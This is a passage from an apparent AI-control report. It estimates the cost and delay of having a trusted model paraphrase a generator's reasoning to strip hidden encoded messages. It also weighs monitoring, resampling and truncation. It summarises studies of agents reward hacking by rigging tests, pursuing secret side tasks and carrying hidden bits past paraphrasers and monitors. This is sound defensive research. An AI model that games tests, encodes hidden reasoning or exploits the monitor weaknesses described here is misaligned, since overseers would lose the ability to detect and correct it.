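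But the 5% covers only the paraphraser. That is the full added cost if the paraphrase goes straight to a user. In the loop, the generator has to read the paraphrase before it can continue, and companies charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* page, which lists current prices, and OpenAI's price list, reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one with any of the two companies' main models. If the paraphrase is as long as the original, reading it adds 20% to the cost of generating the original, four times the whole 2023 estimate.

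### The overhead formula

Let p be the price of writing one token and q the price of reading one, with a subscript p for the paraphraser and g for the generator. Let r be the length of the paraphrase divided by the length of the original. For each token the generator writes, at price p_g, the paraphraser reads one token and writes r tokens, and the generator then reads those r tokens. The extra cost, as a share of what the trace cost to write, is:

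Overhead = (q_p + r p_p + r q_g) / p_g

For example, a trace of 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words, might be split into ten segments of 2,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5, the generator here, at $25 per million tokens written and $5 per million read, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the paraphraser, at $5 and $1. If the paraphrases are as long as the originals, r is 1 and the overhead is (1 + 5 + 5) / 25, or 44%.

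| Step | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator writes the trace | 20,000 | $25 | $0.50 |
| Paraphraser reads it | 20,000 | $1 | $0.02 |
| Paraphraser writes the new version | 20,000 | $5 | $0.10 |
| Generator reads the new version | 20,000 | $5 | $0.10 |

The formula doesn't depend on the number of segments. Rewording the whole trace once at the end would also add 44% to the computing, because each token still goes through the paraphraser once.

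The length of the paraphrase affects the overhead much more. If the paraphraser halves the text, the overhead falls to 24%. If it doubles the text by spelling out steps missing from a terse trace, the overhead rises to 84%, and a deployer who wants this expansion should plan for that increase.

The formula also assumes that the generator writes as much as it would have without rewording, but most of the models von Recum and colleagues tested wrote less, and two wrote far more. In the example, the trace would have to be 31% shorter to offset the rewording.

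The 44% applies only to the cost of the reasoning, which is part of the total bill. In Anthropic's example of a one-hour coding session, Opus 5 reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. The session costs 70.5 cents, including 37.5 cents for writing. Even if everything the model wrote were reasoning, paraphrasing it would add 16.5 cents, or 23% of the total. In practice the share would be smaller, because some of the 15,000 tokens would be code and tool commands, which the paraphraser leaves alone.

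### Prefill and cached text

The 44% figure holds only if each model reads each piece of text once. In some set-ups, one of the models has to reread all the earlier text.

If the paraphraser also receives the earlier segments as context, it reads 2,000 tokens for the first segment, 4,000 for the second, and so on up to 20,000 for the tenth. The total is 110,000 tokens, which cost 11 cents instead of 2 and raise the overhead to 62%.

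If the generator has to reread everything instead, it also reads 110,000 tokens, but at $5 per million, so its reading costs 55 cents instead of 10 cents. Rewording then raises the cost of the trace from 50 cents to $1.17, an overhead of about 134%.

Whether the generator has to do this depends on whether the server keeps the KV cache, which stores the results that prefill computes for each token. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains that a model can prefill many tokens at once but has to write new ones one at a time.

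The results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the paraphraser has just reworded the fourth segment, the stored results for the question and the first three segments are still correct, so the generator only has to prefill the new fourth segment. But if the software changes a single word in the first segment, the generator has to prefill everything from that word on again.

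The ordinary loop never revisits earlier segments, so it avoids this cost if the server keeps its stored results. In the heavier loop that Sheffield and colleagues describe, both models process the whole trace in every round. Over ten rounds, the paraphraser reads and writes 110,000 tokens and the generator reads another 110,000. This adds $1.21, or 242%, consistent with the large increase they expected.

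Customers who rent a model pay separately for stored text. For Opus 5, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal reading price to store text for five minutes, and a tenth of the normal price each time a later request uses it. In the example, storing the 20,000 new tokens costs 12.5 cents. Together, the restarts reuse 90,000 tokens from earlier segments, which costs 4.5 cents. The generator's reading therefore costs 17 cents instead of 10, and the overhead is 58%.

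Rereading a long prompt at every restart can cost far more than the trace itself. Epoch AI gives the example of a request to Opus 5 with 100,000 tokens of stored context, such as a set of documents or the history of a long job. Using that context costs 5 cents per request. If the loop restarts the generator ten times, this adds 50 cents, as much as the trace cost, and the overhead rises from 58% to 158%. Without caching, rereading the context for ten restarts would add $5.

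An agent already stops whenever it calls a tool, because it has to wait for the result. The deployer can avoid some of the extra computing and waiting time by rewording the reasoning only at those stops, though this may make some segments of reasoning long.

### How long the user waits

Suppose the generator writes 60 tokens a second and the paraphraser writes 150. The generator takes 333 seconds to write the 20,000-token trace, and the paraphraser takes 133 seconds to rewrite it. Sending each segment back and forth and starting the models takes about one more second, which adds 10 seconds in total. The user waits 143 seconds longer, so a task that took five and a half minutes now takes almost eight.

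In general, a trace of N tokens in m segments is delayed by:

Extra seconds = rN / s_p + mt

Here s_p is the paraphraser's speed in tokens per second and t is the start-up time for each segment.

This leaves out the time the models spend reading, which is short. Epoch AI measured how long several models took to start replying to prompts of different lengths, and found that each additional 10,000 tokens added about 0.2 seconds for Opus 5. If the generator rereads the whole trace after every segment, it reads 90,000 tokens more than it needs to. This triples the extra cost in the example but adds only about 2 seconds to the total wait.

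The heavier loop is instead slow because the paraphraser has to write 110,000 tokens, which takes over 12 minutes at 150 tokens a second.

The generator and paraphraser can't simply run at the same time, because each segment may depend on the one before. In the divisor problem, the generator's second line uses the 147 from the first. If the generator continued before the paraphraser had finished rewording the first line, it would have to take the 147 from its own original wording, which could also contain a hidden signal. Ignoring that line would avoid the signal, but the generator would then lack the 147.

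The paraphraser's own work is easier to divide. A deployer could have four copies of the paraphraser each reword a quarter of every segment. The writing would take 33 seconds instead of 133, and the total delay would fall from 143 seconds to about 43. If each copy reads the whole segment for context, the cost of the paraphraser's reading rises from 2 cents to 8, and the overhead rises from 44% to 56%. This seems worthwhile where users are waiting, but the copies may write in slightly different styles, a problem that also arose in Anthropic's training test.

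The paraphraser could also start on the first sentences of a segment while the generator is still writing the later ones. It is faster than the generator, so it would have only the last few sentences left to reword when the segment ended. However, it would have to reword each sentence without the later sentences as context.

A paraphraser that reasons before it writes would add much more time than either method saves. With reasoning on, Haiku 4.5 took 18.4 seconds to begin its answer on Anthropic's service, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Ten such pauses would add about three minutes to the example, and Anthropic would also charge for the reasoning tokens. A deployer should normally turn the paraphraser's reasoning off, unless trials show the paraphraser can't follow the generator's traces without it.

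The delay slows only the individual task. While the generator waits for a paraphrase, its hardware can work on other customers' tasks, so the company doesn't lose 143 seconds of the generator's computing time. A customer in a live chat would notice the wait, but it makes no difference for a report that someone will read the next morning.

### Prices and speeds in late 2026

Small models have become very cheap. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists that model at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the price of Haiku 4.5. Prices for the most capable models have fallen much less. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's strongest generally available model at $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version.

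The table applies these prices and OpenAI's to the same 20,000-token trace, split into ten segments. The figures are estimates of what a provider might charge if it offered the loop, because the providers don't let customers reword these models' private reasoning.

| Generator and paraphraser | Each text read once | With charges for stored text | Generator rereads everything at full price |
|---|---|---|---|
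| Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 (the example) | 44% | 58% | 134% |
| Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 29% | 112% |
| Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 57% | 140% |
| Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 23% | 33% | 113% |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 35% | 111% |

With Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, Fable's reasoning trace costs 80 cents to write. Haiku paraphrases it for 1.2 cents, or 1.5% of that, so the paraphrasing cost is an even smaller share than it was in 2023. Fable then reads the paraphrase, which costs 16 cents. Roger and Greenblatt counted the paraphrasing but left out this reading cost, which is now almost all of the overhead and can't be reduced by using a cheaper paraphraser.

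For the same reason, a deployer can afford a better paraphraser than the cheapest one. A model that costs up to ten times as much as Haiku 5.5 would raise the overhead with Fable 5.2 by at most 13.5 percentage points, to 35%. Sonnet 5.5 costs twenty times as much as Haiku 5.5 and brings the overhead to 50%. If a stronger paraphraser avoids even a small loss in accuracy on an expensive task, the extra 23 cents per trace is probably worth paying, provided the developer trusts the stronger model.

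Speeds have changed much less than prices. Artificial Analysis measured Haiku 4.5 at 94.7 tokens a second on Anthropic's service and 138.2 on Amazon's, and Opus 5 at 54.1. The round figures of 60 and 150 in the example are therefore slightly optimistic. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 62.2 tokens a second for that model, and Artificial Analysis gives 54 for GPT-6 Astra at its fastest setting.

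Start-up also takes longer than one second for some models. Epoch AI's measurements imply about 1.5 seconds for GPT-6 Astra and slightly more for Opus 5, not counting the time to read the prompt, but half a second for Claude Sonnet 5. Restarting a large generator and a smaller paraphraser would therefore take about 2 seconds per segment.

If Fable 5.2 is as fast as Fable 5.1, it takes 322 seconds to generate the trace. A paraphraser as fast as Haiku 4.5 on Anthropic's service would add 231 seconds (72%), including start-up. At Haiku 4.5's speed on Amazon's service, it would add 165 seconds (51%). Haiku 5.5 should be faster, since Anthropic describes it as its fastest small model yet. But at the measured speeds, the relative delay is no smaller than the 50% that Roger and Greenblatt estimated in 2023.

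GPT-6 Astra writes more slowly, so the same 231 seconds of rewording would add 62% to its time. At its maximum effort setting, it averages 19.2 minutes per task in Artificial Analysis's main set of tests. If it spent all that time writing reasoning, rewording would raise the average to about 31 minutes.

A customer can shorten the wait by paying for Fable 5.2's fast mode, which runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. At full speed, it would write the trace in about 129 seconds, and the whole loop would take about 360 seconds, not much longer than the ordinary mode takes without rewording. The trace and its rewording would cost $1.93 instead of $0.97. Speeding up the paraphraser, or dividing its work among several copies, would save a similar amount of time for much less money.

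Anthropic's discount for batch processing, by contrast, would make the loop relatively more expensive for most customers. It halves the price of requests that customers don't need answered straight away, but the loop needs ten replies from the generator and ten from the paraphraser, one after another, before the generator can write its answer. A customer would have to submit each as a new batch job and wait for the result, so in practice most would give up the discount. A trace that cost 25 cents in a batch would then cost 72 cents in the loop at the running example's prices. A provider could avoid this by running the whole loop inside one batch job, and the percentages in the table would then stay the same because the discount applies to reading and writing alike.

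### Shorter and longer traces

If each model reads each text only once, the percentage is the same for a trace of any length. If the generator has to reread earlier text, the percentage grows with length, because a longer trace has more segments and each restart involves more text. The table uses Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, with 2,000-token segments throughout and the slower of the two paraphraser speeds.

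| Length of trace | Each text read once | With charges for stored text | Generator rereads everything at full price | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 22% | 27% | 32% | 46 seconds |
| 20,000 tokens | 22% | 29% | 112% | 3.9 minutes |
| 100,000 tokens | 22% | 39% | 512% | 19 minutes |

Losing the server's stored results makes little difference for a short trace, but at 100,000 tokens it multiplies the overhead by 13. The low price of stored text on Fable 5.2, 20 cents per million tokens, keeps the middle column from rising faster. At the older prices of Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5, that column would reach 98% for the longest trace.

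The wait grows in proportion to the length of the trace and is about 72% of the time the generator takes to write it. An extra 19 minutes may be acceptable in a job that already takes the generator 27 minutes, but a provider would have to tell customers to expect it.

A very long trace can also push the paraphraser into a higher price band, because Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. If a trace has 200,000 tokens and the paraphraser rereads all the earlier segments for each new one, without caching, paraphrasing would cost about $4.30, or 54% of the $8 it costs to write the trace with Fable 5.2. If the paraphraser read only the new segment each time, the total would be 12 cents. A sensible compromise is to show the paraphraser the task and the last few segments, which keeps its prompt roughly the same length however long the trace becomes.

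Shorter segments are more of a problem, because the safeguard's effectiveness depends on them. The limit of about 3 hidden bits per segment was for one-kilobyte segments, or about 250 tokens by Anthropic's rule of thumb of four characters per token. The 2,000-token segments in the example are eight times as long, so about 24 bits could pass from each segment to the next.

Cutting the 20,000-token trace into one-kilobyte segments gives 80 segments instead of ten. With two seconds of start-up for each segment, the delay for Fable 5.2 grows from 231 seconds to 371, and the task takes more than twice as long as it would without rewording. The cost overhead rises from 29% to 46% if stored text is charged at a lower rate. If the generator had to reread everything at full price, the overhead would be over 800%.

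On these figures, kilobyte segments are affordable when the server keeps the stored results and the prompt is short. They become expensive when an outside customer pays to reuse a long prompt at every restart. With 100,000 tokens of documents in the prompt, each restart of Fable 5.2 costs 2 cents, so ten segments cost 20 cents and 80 segments cost $1.60, which is twice the price of writing the trace.

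### List prices and the provider's own costs

These percentages describe what a customer would pay at list prices. A provider that runs both models itself has different costs, and Epoch AI points out that a company's prices don't necessarily reflect what it spends to run a model.

Anthropic and OpenAI charge five times as much for writing as for reading on all eight of the main models they now list, from the cheapest to the most expensive. This ratio is unlikely to match the cost of running each model exactly, since Epoch AI's results suggest that the two companies' models handle long texts in different ways. At the measured speeds, Opus 5 reads 10,000 tokens in about 0.2 seconds and takes about three minutes to write as many. That doesn't make writing hundreds of times more expensive for the provider, because a server can write for many customers at once.

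Sonnet 5 takes about 0.13 seconds to read each additional 10,000 tokens, whether the context already contains 100,000 tokens or a million. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the time rises from 0.14 to 0.32 seconds over the same range. Epoch AI attributes the difference to attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones. If every token is compared with all the earlier ones, the work grows with the square of the length. Rewording a segment late in a long job would therefore take more computing with Sol than rewording one near the start, even where the price per token is the same. OpenAI's pricing follows this pattern only roughly. Once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, the price of reading doubles and the price of writing rises by 50%.

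A provider could also run the loop more efficiently than any customer. It can keep the generator's stored results in memory between segments, so the 100,000 tokens of documents would add little to the cost of each restart. A customer has to pay to store those results and pay again at each restart. The provider can also put the two models close together, which removes much of the start-up time.

Rewording also ties up memory. In the example, the task takes 476 seconds with rewording, and for 143 of those seconds its stored results stay in memory while the generator writes nothing for it. On a busy server, the provider could have used that memory for another customer. It can move the results to cheaper storage, but then it has to load them again for every segment. With waits of about 14 seconds per segment, it probably makes sense to leave short contexts in memory and move very long ones.

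A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines pays for hardware by the hour, so the price per token is only a rough guide to its costs. If the machines are idle at night, rewording the reasoning in an overnight job may cost little more than electricity. If they are always busy, the company has to buy more capacity or complete fewer tasks, and it also needs room for the paraphraser. It can measure the overhead by running the same tasks with and without rewording, at its normal load, and comparing the machine-hours. The runs that test for lost accuracy provide most of this data if someone records the time and the number of tokens each model reads and writes.

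## Combining rewording with monitoring, resampling and truncation

Rewording preserves a plainly worded plan, so a deployer who uses it also needs a monitor. When the monitor flags something, the deployer can resample, which means drawing a new output from the generator. Truncation is closer to rewording because it also changes the text that the generator works from. It cuts the reasoning off at some point and makes the generator continue from what is left.

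### What reading the reasoning adds

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already use monitors to check their agents' actions, according to UK AISI's *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors*. A monitor can do much better if it also reads the agent's reasoning.

The clearest figures come from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), which studied one of OpenAI's leading reasoning models during its training. The model had to change software until all the tests passed, and it found that it could cheat by ending the program before all the tests had run or by marking tests as skipped. The researchers counted these cases afterwards by searching the code for the commands involved. A GPT-4o monitor caught 60% of them when it was given only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when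 it was also given the reasoning.

Most of the gain came from the first cheat, where the catch rate rose from 40% to 93%. False alarms hardly changed. The share of flags that matched one of the two cheats fell from 81% to 77%, and some of the unmatched flags were probably for other cheating. GPT-4o was a weaker programmer than the model it monitored, which is encouraging because a deployer's trusted monitor will usually be weaker than the generator.

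In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR gave agents a main task and a secret side task, such as looking up an election result and copying a phrase into a file. It set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of innocent runs. With GPT-5 as the agent, the monitors caught an average of 52% of successful side tasks without access to its reasoning and 80% with access. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose only from 72% to 78%.

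METR had GPT-5's raw reasoning but only summaries of Sonnet's, so the smaller gain from showing monitors Sonnet's reasoning may mean that rewritten reasoning is less useful to a monitor. But the monitors already caught Sonnet fairly often without its reasoning, which left less room to improve, and the two sets of runs were not directly comparable.

Reasoning matters most when the actions look normal. Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, studied 1,095 runs in which an agent had cheated on a command-line coding task. In about 77% of them, the actions alone revealed the cheating. A monitor that caught all of those and only half of the rest would still catch 88.5% overall. That average obscures the monitor's weaker performance on the runs for which the deployer wanted the reasoning, so it is better to report the two groups separately.

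Monitors can't rely on the final answer to make up for information missing from the reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, a study of small open models that pass each token through the same layers several times, found that monitors did much worse when they saw only the actions than when they saw the reasoning.

In several examples in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), more passes made the final answer shorter. The final answer no longer explained how a hint in the question had led to it, although the researchers had asked for a brief explanation. The link was still explicit in the reasoning.

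OpenAI's practice follows this evidence. The GPT-6 Astra system card, excerpted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes a production monitor that reads the inputs, reasoning, tool commands and outputs together. Access to the reasoning misled the monitor in the AISI simulation described earlier, which is a reason to add a second check that sees only the actions. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want developers to publish results for actions alone, reasoning alone and both together, with at least one test in which the reasoning is biased. A deployer can run the same comparison privately.

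### The original, the reworded text, or both

A monitor can read either the generator's original reasoning or the paraphrase, but the original is better evidence of what the generator was trying to do. In one of Baker and colleagues' examples, the agent noted that a real fix would be hard and that it could "fudge" the tests by making a checking function always return true. A paraphraser might write that a simpler version of the function would satisfy the tests. The generator could continue with the same plan from that sentence, but a monitor reading only the paraphrase would not see the word "fudge", which revealed the plan.

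*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) offers a way to make this exact. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the final output. Reasoning can help a monitor only if it carries information about the output that the prompt does not already give, which the paper writes as I(Z;O|X). Now let Z′ be the paraphrase and S the plan that the generator was following when it wrote Z. If the paraphraser sees only the prompt and the reasoning, a standard result called the data processing inequality gives:

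I(Z′;S|X) ≤ I(Z;S|X)

In words, the paraphrase can't contain more evidence of the plan than the original did. At best it contains the same amount.

To interpret what the generator does next, however, a monitor needs both versions, because the generator continues from the paraphrase and no longer has the original. Suppose the paraphraser turns a price estimate into a binding quote, as happened in two of Hristov's early rewrites, and the agent then places an order. If the monitor reads only the original, the order looks deceptive, because the agent treated a price described as an estimate as final. If it reads only the paraphrase, it misses the mistake altogether. Reading both lets it trace the mistake to the paraphraser.

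The amount of evidence lost depends on the kind of edit. Shiromani and Richter had a model neutrally paraphrase the reasoning in cases where only the reasoning revealed the cheating. The monitor's catch rate fell from 91% to 85%, a difference of two cases out of 33. Another edit, which deleted the words that named the cheating but kept the rest, lowered the rate from 97% to 56% over 209 cases. An ordinary paraphraser should produce a result closer to the first, but one that tidies up blunt or informal language will get closer to the second.

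Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that a trace can skip 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication and remain just as easy to monitor, because the monitor already knows that step. A paraphraser can therefore drop such routine steps without hurting monitoring, but the monitor cannot fill in the generator's doubts, motives or asides if the paraphraser drops those.

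The paraphrase can also help a monitor that has trouble interpreting the original. Baker and colleagues give the example of an English-only monitor that has to read reasoning in French. Compact reasoning from newer models causes a milder form of the same problem. Davies and Bearman describe how an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents printed plain-language versions of the agents' reasoning beside the original text. A deployer who rewords reasoning already has such a version and should show it to the monitor beside the original, since a weak paraphraser may have replaced phrases it couldn't interpret with guesses.

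Reading both the original reasoning and the paraphrase roughly doubles the amount of text the monitor has to process, and long transcripts already cause failures. In METR's tests, 23% of runs were too long for GPT-3.5-Turbo to monitor, and METR counted these as runs the monitor had judged innocent. Current models can read longer transcripts, but a long agent job can still exceed their limits. Sending the monitor one segment at a time, with the original and the paraphrase side by side, avoids the problem and makes differences easier to spot.

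The original traces take little space to store. A 20,000-token trace takes up about 80 kilobytes, so a million of them would fit in 80 gigabytes. They have to be kept where the generator's tools can't reach them, because a generator that could open them would get its original wording back, along with any code hidden in it.

A deployer can measure how much evidence paraphrasing removes by showing one monitor the same runs twice, first with the original reasoning and then with the paraphrase. If the test includes only cases that the monitor caught from the original, the catch rate can fall but can't rise, and some of the fall will be due to chance. Guan and colleagues had a related problem when they kept only cases in which a hint seemed to change a model's answers, because many cases passed this filter by luck. They now split the repeated runs of each case at random, use 60% to decide whether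 the case counts, and calculate the score from the other 40%.

### When the monitor should run

The monitor and the paraphraser both take the original segment as input, so they can run at the same time. The software first saves the segment to the log, then sends it to both models. In the running example, with Claude Opus 5 as the generator and Haiku 4.5 in the other roles, rewording a 2,000-token segment takes about 13 seconds. The monitor only reads the segment and writes a short verdict, so it finishes well before the paraphraser and adds no delay.

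A monitor that also checks the paraphrase has to wait until the paraphraser has finished, but the generator can start the next segment in the meantime. Only actions need to wait for the monitor. Before the software runs a tool command or sends a reply, the monitor should have read both versions of everything that led up to it, along with the command itself. At the start-up times assumed earlier, this adds about a second to each action.

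Monitoring costs much less than rewording, because the monitor writes very little and the generator doesn't read its verdicts. The 20,000-token trace costs 50 cents to write. Haiku 4.5 can read it for 2 cents, and ten verdicts of 50 tokens each cost another quarter of a cent, so monitoring adds 4.5% to the cost of the trace. Reading the paraphrases as well raises this to 8.5%. If the monitor instead rereads all the earlier original segments each time, to detect a plan spread over several of them, it reads 110,000 tokens and the added cost is about 23%.

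These figures leave out the tool results that a monitor also has to read, which in agent work can be longer than the reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring all of Astra's external tool use takes significant computing power. Someone also has to respond to the flags. Inside OpenAI, the monitoring system can page staff who can stop the work.

### Why flags are a poor guide to what to reword

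Monitoring all of the reasoning and rewording only what the monitor flags gives almost no protection against encoded reasoning. It does save a great deal of money compared with rewording everything, because monitoring is cheap and rewording is expensive.

Encoded reasoning reads like ordinary text, so a monitor lets through the reasoning that most needs rewording. In Roger and Greenblatt's experiment, for example, a monitor would have had no reason to flag any of the 18 bland opening sentences.

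Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks, ten of which contain encoded reasoning, and rewords only the 50 that its monitor flags for unrelated reasons. On average, those 50 will include half of one encoded task, the same as if the company had picked 50 tasks at random. Rewording them adds only 2.2% to the total cost of reasoning, but that is because the company leaves the other 950 tasks unchanged, including an average of nine and a half of the ten encoded ones.

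Rewording a segment only after the monitor flags it is also badly timed. By then the generator has written the segment and may have used whatever it encoded, so rewording can interfere only with later steps. If the monitor flagged a plan in plain words, the right response is to block the action, draw a fresh output or bring in a person.

Rewording is justified for one kind of flag, where the monitor marks a passage as unintelligible. A paraphrase may make the passage readable, or may show that the paraphraser can't interpret it either. But a generator that encoded its reasoning well would produce text that looked normal, so the monitor would not raise this flag.

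It is better to choose tasks for rewording by how much harm a hidden failure could do. The deployer usually knows this before the generator writes anything, because it depends on which systems the agent can change, what data it can read and how much money it can spend. The software can then start rewording from the first segment. Fixed rules or a trusted model should choose the tasks, because the generator could otherwise avoid the safeguard by labelling its own tasks harmless.

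A company can then cover the same number of tasks, 50, but choose the ones in which encoded reasoning would do the most damage. If a generator encoded its reasoning only when it had something important to hide, encoded reasoning would also be more common in those tasks. No one knows whether generators do this, but choosing tasks by the potential damage makes sense either way.

The monitor should still cover every task. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI thinks its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, but the monitor was not running at the time.

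### Fresh outputs and fresh rewordings

In a system with a paraphraser, resampling can mean getting new reasoning from the generator or getting a new rewording of the same reasoning from the paraphraser. New reasoning can remove a bad plan because it replaces the content. Since a new rewording keeps the content, it is useful only when the paraphraser has made a mistake.

Generating fresh outputs adds little computing if the monitor flags few tasks. For example, if it flags 5% of tasks and the generator redoes each of those once, computing rises by about 5%, compared with 44% for rewording everything. The flagged tasks take another five and a half minutes, and the rest take no longer than before.

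How much a redraw helps depends almost entirely on the monitor. Let b be the share of outputs that are bad, r the share of bad outputs that the monitor catches, and f the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake. If the software keeps drawing until an output passes, and each draw is independent, the share of accepted outputs that are bad is:

b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Suppose 10% of outputs are bad and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If it catches 95% of the bad outputs, only 0.6% of the accepted outputs are bad. If it catches 60%, 4.5% are bad. But if the problem is encoded reasoning, and the monitor flags encoded outputs no more often than good ones, it catches only 5% of them, and 10% of the accepted outputs are still bad. Resampling therefore can't replace rewording as a safeguard against encoded reasoning, even if it takes much less compute.

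Baker and colleagues tested resampling by drawing up to 32 solutions until one passed a GPT-4o monitor that read only the reasoning. They point out that any bad behaviour that gets through is the kind the monitor can't detect. Resampling made almost no difference to how often an agent cheated when it had learned in training not to trigger the monitor.

Midway through training, the ordinary version of their agent cheated so often, and stated its intention so plainly, that all 32 solutions to a problem often failed the check. Draws for the same task are not independent, because whatever made the first one bad may also affect the next. If every flagged task used all 32 attempts, redrawing on 5% of tasks would add 155% to the computing, compared with 5% for a single redraw. A limit of one or two redraws, followed by a refusal or a human review, keeps the added computing predictable. The deployer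 should also record repeated failures, because they are useful information about the task or the generator.

Rewording by segment makes a redraw even cheaper. If the monitor flags the seventh segment, the software can return to the end of the sixth and request a new seventh for 5 cents instead of 50. This works if the problem began in the seventh segment. If the generator set up its plan three segments earlier, the paraphraser will have preserved the plan and the new segment may continue it, so the software should return to the beginning after a second flag.

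A new paraphrase of one segment costs 1.2 cents, or 2.4% of the price of the trace, and takes about 14 seconds. The software should check each paraphrase before the generator reads it. Otherwise, replacing a faulty paraphrase also means discarding everything the generator wrote based on it.

The check should compare the paraphrase with the original for lost facts, as Hristov's did with condensed notes. It should not pick the paraphrase that leads the generator to the best answer, because if the generator's performance depended on a hidden code, that test would favour wording that preserved the code. Choosing one of eight paraphrases can restore up to three bits of hidden information, about as much as Roger and Greenblatt estimate a kilobyte of reworded text can carry.

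### Cutting the reasoning short

Truncation removes hidden and useful content in equal proportion. Cutting the last quarter of a trace removes about a quarter of the room for hidden information and leaves any encoded information in the rest intact. Rewording removes nearly all of that room and is meant to preserve the useful content, so truncation is a far weaker defence against encoding for each word it affects. However, truncation saves money, and much of what it removes turns out not to matter to the answer.

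Models often settle on an answer well before they stop writing. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracked the answer that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, would have given at each point in its reasoning. The answer changed in only 32% of questions, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after settling on it. Stopping early saved 500 tokens and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. Saving 1,000 tokens on questions with numerical answers lowered it by about 4%.

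In other tests, too, removing roughly the last quarter of the reasoning usually had little effect on accuracy. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) divided traces into segments at the points where the model was least certain what to write next. Dropping the final segment removed 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) kept the first 75% of each trace and also found almost no loss. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) cut about 25% of tokens on hard maths problems, with an average loss of no more than 2%. Results were similar on science questions and on a closed Gemini model.

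Deeper cuts clearly reduce accuracy, but the amount varies. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, removing 67.4% of the tokens lowered accuracy by 8.6%. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* kept only the first quarter of the reasoning and lost more than half of the previously correct answers. The studies used different models and problems, and one cut at natural breaks while the other cut at fixed fractions of the length.

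Where the reasoning is cut seems to matter a good deal. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) trained a detector to find the sentence at which a model commits to its answer. Stopping there saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the original accuracy. Cutting at a fixed fraction of the trace lost more accuracy on every set of unfamiliar problems, and the gap was widest on AIME 2025, the competition with the longest traces. Even the better method lost substantial accuracy, since a model that scored 90% would fall to about 80%.

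Truncating a model's reasoning sometimes improves its answer, since a model that keeps reasoning after reaching the right answer can switch to a wrong one. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), truncating at a step written after the model had settled on its answer preserved or improved correctness more often than truncating at a comparable step elsewhere in the same trace.

A hard limit on length is the crudest form of truncation. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) gave a model 512 tokens for each of 1,319 grade-school maths problems. The model got 99.0% right when it finished its reasoning within the limit and 31.8% when it was cut off. The problems it didn't finish were probably harder on average, so the limit doesn't explain the whole gap. But a model stopped mid-calculation often has no answer to give, and with a limit of 128 tokens, almost none of the unfinished traces contained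 one. A deployer who wants a limit should base it on the lengths of the generator's ordinary traces, so that it affects only unusually long ones.

A small outside model can decide when to stop the reasoning. The generator is a poor choice for this because its developers do not fully trust it. *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds an end-of-reasoning marker to the text so far and measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. When this uncertainty stops changing, further reasoning is unlikely to change the answer, so the software ends it. The method saved 12% to 22% of tokens on two sets of maths problems without harming accuracy. A model with 1.5 billion parameters could decide when to stop a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and one with 4 billion could do the same for Claude 3.7.

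Most of this evidence comes from maths and other questions with one correct answer, and from models that write at length. Astra's traces are already compact, so they probably contain less that a deployer can cut without hurting performance. An agent also uses its reasoning for more than one answer, so a passage that adds nothing to the next command may contain a fact the agent needs ten commands later.

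The text after the answer is worth removing for security, even though the answer doesn't depend on it. A generator could use that text to send a message to another agent or to a later stage of the job without making its answer less accurate. Cutting the text prevents this and has little downside. It does much less to stop encoded steps that help produce the answer, because those have to come before it.

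The software can stop the generator before it writes the last part, or let it finish and then discard that part. Stopping early saves time and money but gives the monitor less to read. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that shorter reasoning could provide less evidence, though they had not yet seen this cause problems. If the software discards the text afterward, the generator still has to write everything, but the monitor gets the full original. For high-stakes tasks, the extra evidence is probably worth the extra tokens.

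Truncation should come before rewording, so that the deployer doesn't pay to reword text that the generator will never use. In the running example, stopping a quarter early leaves 15,000 tokens, which cost 37.5 cents to write and 16.5 cents to reword. Compared with the full trace and no safeguard, the total of 54 cents is only 8% more, and the total time of about 358 seconds is 25 seconds longer.

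No one seems to have measured how accurate a model remains when its reasoning is both reworded and cut short. The combined loss of accuracy may be greater than the sum of the separate losses, because rewording makes many models check their work less, and truncation removes the last part of a trace, where they often do their checking. A deployer who wants to use both should test them together in the runs described earlier, even if each causes only a small loss on its own.

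### The combinations compared

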